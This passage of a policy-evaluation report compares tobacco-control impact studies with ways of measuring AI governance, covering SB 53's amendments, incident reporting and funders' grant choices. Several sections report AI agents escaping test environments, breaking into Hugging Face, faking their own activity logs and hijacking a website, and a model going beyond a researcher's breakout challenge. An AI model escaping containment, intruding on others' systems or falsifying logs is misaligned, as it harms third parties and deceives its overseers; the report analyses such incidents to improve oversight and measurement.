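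A more recent model shows how much the other inputs matter. *The impact of restricting US cigarette sales to state-controlled outlets* models a policy that no state in the study had adopted. For Pennsylvania, where smoking kills about 24,700 people a year, the modellers assumed that the restriction would cut cigarette consumption by 3.8%, and that half of this would come from people quitting or never starting. They estimated 1,585 fewer deaths over 20 years (range 735 to 2,773), or about 0.3% of smoking deaths over that period. The benefit is small partly because it took at least five years to appear in the model. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) projects even further ahead, because laws against selling tobacco to people under 21 mostly affect people who would die decades later. It estimates that these laws could avert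 up to 526,000 deaths by 2100 if fully enforced.

In January 2014, a team that included Levy and Theodore Holford, a biostatistician at Yale, published the best-known estimate of past deaths prevented. They estimated that tobacco control had prevented 8 million premature deaths in the United States since the Surgeon General's report of 1964, while 17.6 million people had died from smoking. According to the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago*, those who benefited gained 19.6 years of life on average. The share of premature deaths prevented rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% between 2004 and 2012.

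These figures depend heavily on what would have happened to smoking after 1964. Classical FM (2019) reports that the researchers assumed it would have stayed fairly stable or declined among men, and stayed fairly stable or grown among women. This assumption is reasonable, because more than 42% of adults smoked in the years before the report and women's smoking had been catching up with men's, but it can't be tested. If a quarter of the later fall would have happened anyway, the total would drop to roughly 6 million.

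The estimate depends just as much on how tobacco control is defined. Kenneth Warner, one of the researchers, explains in The Dish's *The Lives Saved By Tobacco Control* (2014) that he counts everything private, voluntary and public bodies did to reduce the harm from smoking, including the 1964 report itself. The 8 million is therefore an estimate of what Americans gained by acting on the news that smoking kills, and is much too broad to measure what campaigners achieved. In one respect it is too low, because it leaves out deaths from second-hand smoke.

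Other modellers estimated a smaller effect. Holford attributed 30% of the increase in a 40-year-old man's life expectancy since 1964 to tobacco control, according to Fred Hutch's *8 million lives saved over 50 years by quitting smoking* (2014). *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates* (van Meijgaard and Fielding, 2012) attributed 9% of the total gain since 1960 for men and 14% for women. Its model covered 20 causes of death at once, so it allowed for the possibility that a person who escapes lung cancer may soon die of something else. The two results are also not quite comparable, because Holford's covers only gains after the age of 40 and so excludes the fall in infant and child deaths, which had little to do with cigarettes.

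### Did the tobacco treaty work?

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits countries to measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free places and advertising bans. By 2019 it bound 181 countries, including all but 13 members of the United Nations. Such wide membership leaves evaluators with almost no countries from which to build a synthetic control.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, used data from 71 countries for 1970 to 2015 to compare cigarette consumption before and after the treaty was adopted in 2003. Their first method, interrupted time series analysis, tested whether the trend changed after that date. Cigarettes smoked per adult had been falling since about 1985, and the fall did not speed up. Their second method used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development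 to forecast what people would have smoked after 2003 if the earlier relationships had held. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast. But the gap would have had to exceed 364 to fall outside the model's 95% prediction interval, so the treaty could have had a sizeable effect in either direction without the researchers detecting it.

The global average also combined opposite results in rich and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in rich countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in poor and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that tobacco companies might have responded to strict rules in rich countries by moving their marketing to poorer ones. Rising incomes could also explain the increase, because they made cigarettes more affordable.

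Hoffman and colleagues accept that the treaty's measures work in countries that carry them out, and cite Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, among other evidence. They doubt only that the treaty itself sped up progress. Forrest and colleagues, who work for an alliance of groups that supports the treaty, replied that signing was never going to be enough. They pointed out that poorer countries were spending at most one cent per person on tobacco control, when an effective programme would cost about 11 cents. They make a good case for more money, but largely concede the point about the treaty.

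In *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), Yach, Latif and Yurekli agreed with the overall conclusions but stressed the long-term value of treaties and wanted more emphasis on quitting and on less harmful products. Derek Yach had helped develop the treaty at WHO. By 2019 all three worked for a foundation that received $80 million a year from the tobacco company Philip Morris International, although the foundation's bylaws barred the company from influencing its work.

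Paraje and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024. They also used interrupted time series, but looked at smoking among people under 25 and quitting among people aged 45 to 59. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than expected from earlier trends, and 2 million more people had quit.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cigarettes per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at 45 to 59 |
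| Data | National consumption figures for 71 countries, including China | Modelled estimates based on surveys, for 170 countries without China |
| Start of the treaty's effect | 2003, with other dates as checks | The year each country ratified |
| Overall result | No detectable acceleration | Faster decline in young smokers, more quitting |
| Rich countries | Consumption fell faster than forecast | Youth smoking fell more slowly than before |
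| Poorer countries | Consumption was higher than forecast | Youth smoking fell faster, especially in the poorest |

Paraje and colleagues criticised the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for measuring the treaty's effect from 2003, when only five countries had ratified it, and for using data back to 1970. The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because Hoffman and colleagues had repeated their analysis using each country's own ratification date and found similar results. The second is fairer, since smoking in the 1970s is a poor guide to the trend in 2003.

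The newer study has serious weaknesses too. Its data come from a model that fills in missing years and smooths the results, and smoothing can cause errors in a method that looks for sudden changes in a trend. Hoffman and colleagues had compiled their own dataset to avoid this problem. Paraje and colleagues acknowledged it and got similar results from 65 countries with many surveys. But the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 24 million runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The estimate also extends a curved trend ten years into the future, so a small error in the curve can become a large error in the number of smokers.

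Another study, *FCTC ratification, smoking prevalence, and GDP per capita*, links each additional year since ratification to a fall of 0.36 percentage points in male smoking. This adds little evidence that ratification caused the fall, because years since ratification rise steadily and would be associated with any long decline in smoking, whatever the cause.

The numbers in the two main studies can both be right, since young people may smoke less while older smokers buy more. But the studies differ on where progress accelerated, which makes it hard to credit the treaty with either result. The evidence that taxes reduce smoking is much stronger. In the 23 countries where tax as a share of the cigarette price rose by at least ten percentage points, youth smoking was 22% below the earlier trend after ten years, compared with 7% in the other countries. Governments that raise taxes probably take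 other steps to reduce smoking, but the result fits what researchers know about how prices affect smoking.

### What AI policy can borrow

AI laws also differ between states and countries, so evaluators could copy some of these methods. Synthetic control could work for a law against a common local harm, such as discrimination by hiring software, if states had recorded the harm in the same way for years beforehand. ASSIST's approach would suit comparing states by how much they spend on enforcing their AI laws.

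The effects of frontier safety laws are harder to measure. A cigarette tax in California mainly affects people who buy cigarettes there, whereas SB 53 applies to companies whose models people use everywhere. If the law makes a model safer, it is safer in Texas too, so a comparison between the two states would show no effect. An evaluator could compare companies instead, but there are few of them. If one of twelve companies came under a new rule, a placebo test could not give a probability below 1 in 12, or 8.3%, even if that company changed far more than the rest.

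The larger obstacle is that AI policy has no measurable risk factor known to predict serious harm, as smoking predicts death. Researchers learned how many people smoking kills by following smokers and non-smokers until large numbers of both had died. They can't compare AI companies with and without outside audits this way, because they would have to wait until enough of them had caused a catastrophe. A modeller could still build a version of SimSmoke for AI and enter a 2% annual risk of catastrophe and a 10% reduction from audits. The result would be a reduction of 0.2 percentage points a year, but this would only be the modeller's two guesses multiplied together. Before such a model could be useful, researchers would have to test whether anything they can measure about AI companies predicts serious harm.

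## Which intermediate indicators say something about AI risk?

An intermediate indicator is an observable result between an activity and its final goal. AI safety groups usually aim to lower the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can measure that chance, so funders look instead at laws passed, companies' safety plans or incidents reported. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a disease takes decades to kill, and they have worked out when they can use an early measurement in place of the outcome.

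### The test from medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of something patients care about more, such as survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a good surrogate must predict the final outcome and capture the whole effect of the treatment on that outcome. If it does both, patients with the same reading do equally well whether or not they took the treatment. In symbols, P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

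The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. CAST, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The researchers first gave each patient a drug, then randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it suppressed to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

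Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but counting them didn't capture all of the drugs' effects. The drugs probably triggered deadlier rhythms in some patients, which nobody could detect by counting the beats the drugs suppressed.

Counting published safety plans could mislead in a similar way. Suppose AI companies that publish a plan have a 1% annual risk of a serious accident, and companies without a published plan have a 3% risk. If the difference exists only because careful companies are more willing to publish, a law that makes the others publish will leave their risk at 3%. A law could even increase the risk by giving the public false reassurance, which the indicator would not show if every company complied. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stronger predecessor of California's SB 53, he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's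 *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

No indicator of AI catastrophe can pass Prentice's test today, because the test requires data on catastrophes. As a weaker alternative, evaluators can check whether an indicator predicts less serious events that do happen, such as models escaping from test environments, and ask how the indicator might improve while the danger grew.

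### A ladder of indicators

The indicators that AI policy groups use run from the group's own activity to a company's or government's ability to handle an emergency.

| Rung | Measure | Source | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and citations | Briefings held, reports cited | The group's records, hearing transcripts | Officials meet many people whose advice they ignore | Ask officials whose advice they used, without naming the group |
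| Changed positions | Legislators or officials who moved | Dated vote counts, drafts, statements | Someone else may have persuaded them | Trace the few decisions that could have changed the result |
| Enacted text | Clauses in force | The statute and its earlier drafts | A bill can keep its name and lose its main provisions | Apply the text to known incidents |
| Funded enforcement | Budget, staff, investigations, penalties | State budgets, court files | An agency may have staff but see only what companies send it | Count the problems it found that companies had not volunteered |
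| Company compliance | Share of commitments kept | Safety plans, audits, whistleblowers | Companies can make commitments that are easy to keep | Let outsiders audit a random sample |
| Detecting and stopping a dangerous system | Share of dangerous systems caught, and time to stop them | Drills, incident timelines | Staff may prepare for the drill, or the planted problem may be too easy | Have outsiders design unannounced drills |

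The closer an indicator is to the risk, the harder it is to credit any one group for a change in it. A group decides how many meetings to hold, which is one reason that groups such as the Center for AI Policy, an American lobbying organisation, have reported activity counts. Whether a company can stop a dangerous model depends mostly on its own engineers and managers. Activity counts show a funder what the group did, and measures of companies' ability to stop dangerous models show how ready the world is, but judging the group's contribution requires evidence from the indicators in between.

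### What passing SB 53 achieved

SB 53 is a good case for testing the "enacted text" rung because its drafts are public and a major incident happened in its first year. Two California State Assembly analyses of the bill, from July and September 2025, show how the text changed. In the table, "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Provision | July 2025 | September 2025 |
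|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030, under a committee amendment | None |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it caused death, injury or damage to money or property | Reportable if it caused death or injury |
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Reportable | Reportable if it led to death or injury |
| Model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test for deception | Reportable | Reportable if it showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe |
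| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents |
| Size of a catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |

Only the last change made the law broader. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. According to the September analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns.

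To measure how much these amendments weakened the bill, an evaluator can back-test them by applying each version of the text to incidents that happened later. For example, Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the Hugging Face break-in. The July wording would probably have required a report, either because OpenAI had lost control of a model that damaged another company's property or because the agents had deceived their developer. The final wording didn't, according to the state's emergency office. Mission Local adds that SB 53 didn't cover similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, or an incident in May when OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

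Back-testing benefits from hindsight, since nobody drafting the bill in 2025 knew which incidents were coming. But supporters of a bill could invent ten plausible incidents before a vote and see how many each amendment would exclude.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the final version of the law, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting leave room for experimentation and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This is a fair argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker defence of a narrow reporting duty, because a state needs reports to learn which risks companies have already demonstrated.

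According to Senator Wiener's office, SB 53 codified commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Making a promise binding is still useful if the company would otherwise have dropped it. The law requires a large developer to follow its published framework and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, the law doesn't prescribe a particular standard, so a company can lower its own. An evaluator could count the commitments that companies have weakened since January 2026 and read the reasons they gave.

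### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

On 10 August, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the committee responsible for it, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Outsiders know even less because incident reports are confidential, and even the versions legislators see may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The narrower whistleblower protections removed another way of learning about violations.

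The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active. At the end of September, his department announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state wants damages and a court order to stop the risky activities (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

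The lawsuit is good evidence that California will act against an AI company, but poor evidence that SB 53 works. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Unfair competition claims in California can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part. But Bonta could have brought a case under the older laws without SB 53, so an advocate who credits SB 53 with the suit would need to show that the suit depended on it.

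From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero in the first report would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that no incident qualified or that companies failed to report those that did. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, but want California to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

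### New York and the European Union

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The New York and Illinois laws share its main elements, which American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Advocates can count three laws, but any serious flaw in California's design may also be in the other two.

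New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost a major provision. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. RAISE still looks stronger than SB 53 on enforcement, because it creates a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, sets a shorter reporting deadline and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about compliance.

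The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The number of signatures is a weak indicator, because signing takes little effort and companies could have already planned to do what the code requires.

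The code's text is more informative. Under the code, companies should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if nobody is hurt, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might well qualify. They should also have their riskiest models evaluated by outsiders, with some exceptions. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, not the public. To compare the code with SB 53, an evaluator could ask the AI Office which of the 2026 incidents companies had reported and how quickly.

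### Why reported incidents went up

In July 2026, when KQED covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Anthropic and Meta disclosed further incidents over the summer. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A month later, the attorney general's complaint alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

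The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen, what share of them the company notices and what share it discloses. A hypothetical example shows how little the total reveals:

| | Actual incidents | Share noticed | Share disclosed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 | 25% | 20% | 2 |
| Second year, if the danger fell | 30 | 60% | 50% | 9 |
| Second year, if the danger rose | 180 | 25% | 20% | 9 |

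Reports rise from two to nine whether incidents fall by a quarter or more than quadruple.

All three factors could have contributed to the rise in 2026. Models became more capable, the Hugging Face break-in gave companies a reason to search their records, and Bonta's subpoenas pressured OpenAI to disclose more. SB 53's reporting duty probably contributed little, since it didn't cover the main incidents. The gap between 19 published cases and more than 80 admitted ones suggests that the public record was far from complete, although the two counts may use different definitions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full set of incidents it knew of.

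KQED pointed out that companies that had revealed nothing may still have had similar failures, so a ranking by public incidents would reward companies for not disclosing their failures.

An evaluator needs a denominator to interpret a total like 80. OpenAI lost control in one in 100 tests if it ran 8,000 comparable tests, but in one in 100,000 if it ran 8 million. If a company runs ten times as many agents and has twice as many incidents, its rate of incidents per agent has fallen by 80%, which suggests better control, but the public still faces twice as many incidents.

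The severity of an incident also matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency grades nuclear events from 0 to 7, and each step up is roughly ten times as serious. A simple scale for AI could separate an escape attempt that the company blocked, an escape with no outside victim, a break-in at another organisation, a break-in that exposed sensitive data or caused major damage, and an incident that killed or injured someone. It should also record whether anyone had told the model to escape. KQED reports that an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked, and only those further actions resemble what happened at OpenAI.

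A scale like this would grade incidents by the harm they caused, not by how close they came to catastrophe. Estimating how close they came would require something like the precursor analysis used for nuclear plants.

Who noticed the intrusion first may be the most useful detail. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down itself, and the complaint says that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it days later. On the ladder's top rung, that was a failure of both detection and stopping. If developers' own monitors caught 90% of known escapes next year, up from 50%, that would be better news than a fall in the total number of known escapes.

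Even this share covers only known escapes. To estimate how many incidents everyone missed, two teams can search the same records separately. Suppose the company finds 60 incidents, outside reviewers find 20, and 15 are on both lists. The company found 15 of the reviewers' 20, so its detection rate is about 75%, and the true total is about 60 divided by 0.75, or 80. Ecologists use this method to count fish. The estimate is too low if both teams miss the same well-hidden incidents, which is a particular worry with agents that falsify logs.

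OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face break-in. But Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. A state that wanted to estimate missed incidents would need broader access.

### Ratings, expert surveys and forecasts

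The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes a safety index of leading companies twice a year. Independent experts grade the companies, mainly on public information. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, C+, followed by OpenAI with C. A year later, they were the only two developers known to have had containment failures. The grades may still have been right, because the index gives credit for openness and open companies disclose more failures. Public incident counts therefore can't show whether the index measures safety. To test that, researchers would have to compare the grades with audited incident rates or the results of drills.

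Ratings based on public statements also inherit any errors in those statements. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it had strict controls on its testing, then failed to follow its own policies. If that is true, OpenAI's grade was probably too high. Ratings are more reliable for tracking one company's promises over time. KQED reports that a recent edition of the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they crossed certain red lines. Readers can check this by comparing old and new documents.

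Expert surveys can help an evaluator choose indicators. In Räuker and Aird's *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023), 107 specialists rated how they would feel about funding going to 53 possible goals. Räuker and Aird invited people they thought were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to the distant future, so respondents probably shared many assumptions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023) found that 98% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI labs should undergo outside audits of their models. This supports treating the loss of SB 53's audit clause as serious, but it isn't evidence that audits prevent disasters, because experts can be confident and wrong, as many cardiologists were about the heart drugs tested in CAST.

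Conditional forecasts can be badly misleading about a policy's effect. Forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and if it doesn't, and an evaluator treats the difference as the law's effect. But whatever causes the law to pass may also be related to the risk.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major AI incident next year. An audit law has an 80% chance of passing after an incident and a 20% chance otherwise. The chance of an incident followed by the law is 16%, and so is the chance of the law passing without an incident. So if the law passes, there is a 50% chance that an incident came first. If it fails, the chance that there was an incident is about 6%. Forecasters who know this should predict more danger in worlds where the law passes, even if the law makes everyone safer.

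One remedy is to ask forecasters to hold everything fixed until the day of the vote and then compare the two results. That removes the influence of earlier incidents, but nobody can score the answer because only one result will happen. Forecasters' estimates of the underlying risk also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records and 3% among AI experts. Someone whose estimate is 0.38% can't credit any law with preventing more than 0.38 percentage points of that risk.

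Forecasts about the middle of the ladder are more useful because they resolve within a year or two. Before RAISE takes effect, a funder could ask for the probability that New York's new office will publish a finding against a developer by the end of 2028. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. Bad scores on such questions would be a reason to doubt that someone can forecast catastrophes, though good scores wouldn't prove that they can.

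### When people aim at the measure

An indicator can lose its value once people have a reason to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the early 2000s the British government told ambulance services in England to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes real improvements, but also services that had "corrected" their times to fall under eight minutes.

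If funders reward AI policy groups for laws passed, the groups have a reason to accept almost any amendment that helps a bill pass. Sometimes they should, since a weak law may be easier to strengthen than a defeated bill is to revive. A funder can reduce the temptation to concede too much by asking a group, before negotiations begin, which clauses are so important that it would rather see the bill fail than pass without them.

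Incident reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never looks can't miss it. Disclosures can also be used against a company in court, and a figure OpenAI gave to the state has appeared in a lawsuit against it. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that promptly report escapes they caught themselves, without protecting those that ignore warnings or hurt someone.

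### A worked scorecard

Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, assesses applicants on criteria that include their theory of change, track record and strategic judgment (*Request for Proposals*). A scorecard can make the track record more concrete. The example below uses invented figures for Northgate, a hypothetical group that spent two years campaigning for a state law requiring outside audits of AI developers.

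| Rung | Result | Check | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings and citations | 140 briefings, nine citations in hearings | Three of 12 officials named Northgate unprompted | Some officials used its advice |
| Changed positions | Four legislators came to support the bill | Dated emails link two of them to a Northgate memo | Probably contributed to two decisions |
| Enacted text | The audit law passed | The final text covers five of eight test incidents, and the first draft covered seven | Useful, but weaker than planned |
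| Funded enforcement | The state funded four of ten posts | The office has opened no investigations | Weak |
| Company compliance | Two of five companies have hired an auditor | No audit is complete | Too early to judge |
| Detecting and stopping a dangerous system | No company has held a drill | None | Unknown |

The evaluator shouldn't add these indicators up, because 140 briefings would then make up for the missing drills. A better summary is an estimate of the probability that the campaign produced audits that work.

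Suppose the evaluator thinks the bill had a 40% chance of passing without Northgate and a 50% chance with it. Since the bill passed, the probability that it passed because of Northgate is 10 in 50, or 20%. Suppose also that the state has a 60% chance of funding the remaining posts, that companies have a 50% chance of complying if it does, and that there is no chance of working audits unless both happen. Multiplying the three figures gives a 6% chance that Northgate's campaign will have produced working audits.

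The estimate rises to 10% if the state funds the posts next year and falls to zero if it refuses. Another hundred briefings would hardly change it unless they helped to win the funding. The estimate does not include how much working audits would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The evaluator should leave that figure blank, and Northgate should have to argue for it separately in its theory of change.

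## How can funders choose grants when the outcome cannot be observed?

Funders of preventive policy work have to choose between applicants, and later decide whether to renew their grants, without seeing the outcome they are paying for. Some rely on the judgment of experienced staff. Others score applicants against written criteria, or try to estimate how much risk each grant would remove.

### The case for trained judgment

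In 2011 Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked at a large foundation, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluating advocacy is a craft, not a science. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which had both spent many years and large sums working out policies, courting businesses and building public support. In 2010 health care reform became law, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck, in which case a funder would learn very little by copying the winning campaign. Successful tactics also become less effective as more groups use them, as happened with flooding Congress with phone calls to show mass support.

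Teles and Schmitt advised funders to support many organisations and strategies, and to judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. If a funder makes 20 grants, each might have a 5% chance of producing a major policy win if the funder chooses well, or 1% if it chooses badly. One failure would then be almost no evidence about the funder's skill, because 95% of well-chosen grants fail, compared with 99% of badly chosen ones. But the chance that all 20 fail is 36% for a good funder and 82% for a bad one. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the funder chooses well should therefore be about 30% confident after 20 failures, or 78% confident after one or more wins.

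This approach treats the grants as independent, though a single election can make many of them fail at once. It also requires observable successes. If all 20 grants aim to prevent the same AI catastrophe, the funder can count the laws they helped to pass but can't average their effects on the catastrophe itself.

Teles and Schmitt also suggested that funders evaluate advocates instead of particular acts of advocacy, looking for an organisation's ability to notice political changes, understand its opponents and adapt. Funders can read what grantees write, as the staff of many conservative foundations did, rather than ask them for metrics. They can also ask people in the field which groups policymakers take seriously, although rivals for the same money may be too harsh and friends too generous.

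Professional evaluators replied to Teles and Schmitt's essay on the website of the Stanford Social Innovation Review. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can help advocates work out which of their assumptions was wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer, who ran a centre for this kind of evaluation, pointed out that the essay had ignored a decade of work on the subject. Teles and Schmitt responded by citing one of the field's own planning guides, which lists 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts. They argued that anyone who picks a few of these is already using judgment and should admit it. That is true, but an evaluator who writes down the choice lets critics dispute it.

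In 2023, Firetail, a consultancy that admires the essay, interviewed Teles and his co-author about it for *A shield not a sword*. Teles had wanted to give people something to use against funders who demanded "vanity metrics" such as downloads and retweets. He illustrated the importance of timing by comparing politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, spun once a day. Taken literally, the comparison means that an advocate with one bullet would wait 55 years on average for the gun to fire, and a three-year grant would have about a 5% chance of covering the day it does. Teles still thought measurement was useful when a group wants to improve its own work, but worried that it turns into an audit once a donor starts looking.

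This argument has a gap when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. People train their judgment by finding out when they were wrong. Teles and Schmitt's model for a good evaluator is an intelligence analyst, who often eventually learns whether a predicted coup took place. Someone who funds work to prevent an AI catastrophe may never learn whether their judgment was right.

### The Center for AI Policy

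The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress to require outside audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a government office block a system if the audit was inadequate. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience and grew to ten staff. By May 2025 it had about $150,000 left and needed $1.6 million a year. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed to the public for money and listed what the group had done in under two years, including 406 meetings with congressional staff, 20 events, 46 press appearances and 14 research papers.

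CAIP's best evidence of influence was that congressional offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills. Green-Lowe gave examples of what such edits did, including increasing the powers of a safety office. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe would not name the offices, because that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. If CAIP cost about $2 million in all, a figure Green-Lowe used later, it spent about $4,900 per meeting, or $670,000 per accepted set of edits. A funder can't tell whether either price was good without knowing what the meetings and edits changed.

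A former employee who wrote about the group later that year said of its impact, "we don't really know." Much of CAIP's work was preparation. Green-Lowe thought Congress was most likely to act after a disaster or a "warning shot", and wanted a finished bill and trusted contacts to be ready when it did. CAIP closed in mid-2025, about a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in may have been the kind of event CAIP was preparing for, but nobody knows whether CAIP would have made good use of it.

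The former employee offered several explanations for the closure. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and disagreed internally about strategy, and two founding members had left early. Funders may also have set too high a bar for advocacy because they feared it would backfire, and may have preferred research because it was what they knew. Green-Lowe estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the teams choosing the grants had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate.

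Both writers are insiders with a stake in the answer. Green-Lowe was defending the organisation, and the former employee was urging readers to give to advocacy. But the former employee also admitted to seeing CAIP's own mistakes as more important after talking with people who knew the funders. This admission deserves extra weight because it goes against the writer's interest.

The funders' views are known mainly from emails that Green-Lowe published. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, praised CAIP's policy ideas but had "doubts about CAIP's political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was not strong enough. It said it set an especially high bar for groups with CAIP's tax status. These groups can lobby freely, but money for them is scarce because their donors get no tax deduction. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, wrote that CAIP was doing good work but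 that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which made smaller grants, worried that CAIP was confusing the public about the difference between unreliable AI and AI that could kill everyone. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier supporter of CAIP, had relied mainly on the opinions of people in Washington.

If several funders refused a group because of the same gossip, their refusals may be little more than one piece of evidence. Suppose a funder is twice as likely to refuse a weak group as a good one. Five independent refusals would then have a likelihood ratio of 32 in favour of the group being weak, but five refusals based on the same gossip would have a ratio of only 2.

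Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported Encode as well as CAIP, so the refusals don't show that these funders opposed advocacy in general. Doubts about CAIP itself were probably part of the reason. A ratio of three researchers to one advocate doesn't prove bias either, since nobody knows the right ratio. Green-Lowe's complaint about the process is stronger. CAIP's funding fell by more than half within a year, and its director could not find out what the group would have had to do to keep it.

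### Would written criteria help?

Green-Lowe concluded from the experience that AI governance funders get almost no feedback on which grants work, unlike funders of malaria programmes, who can see what happens to malaria rates and gradually choose better grants. An AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and by then it may be too late to change the grants. Experience may therefore make AI governance grantmakers more confident without making them more accurate. Green-Lowe argued that they should publish written criteria, with a number of points for each, before anyone applies.

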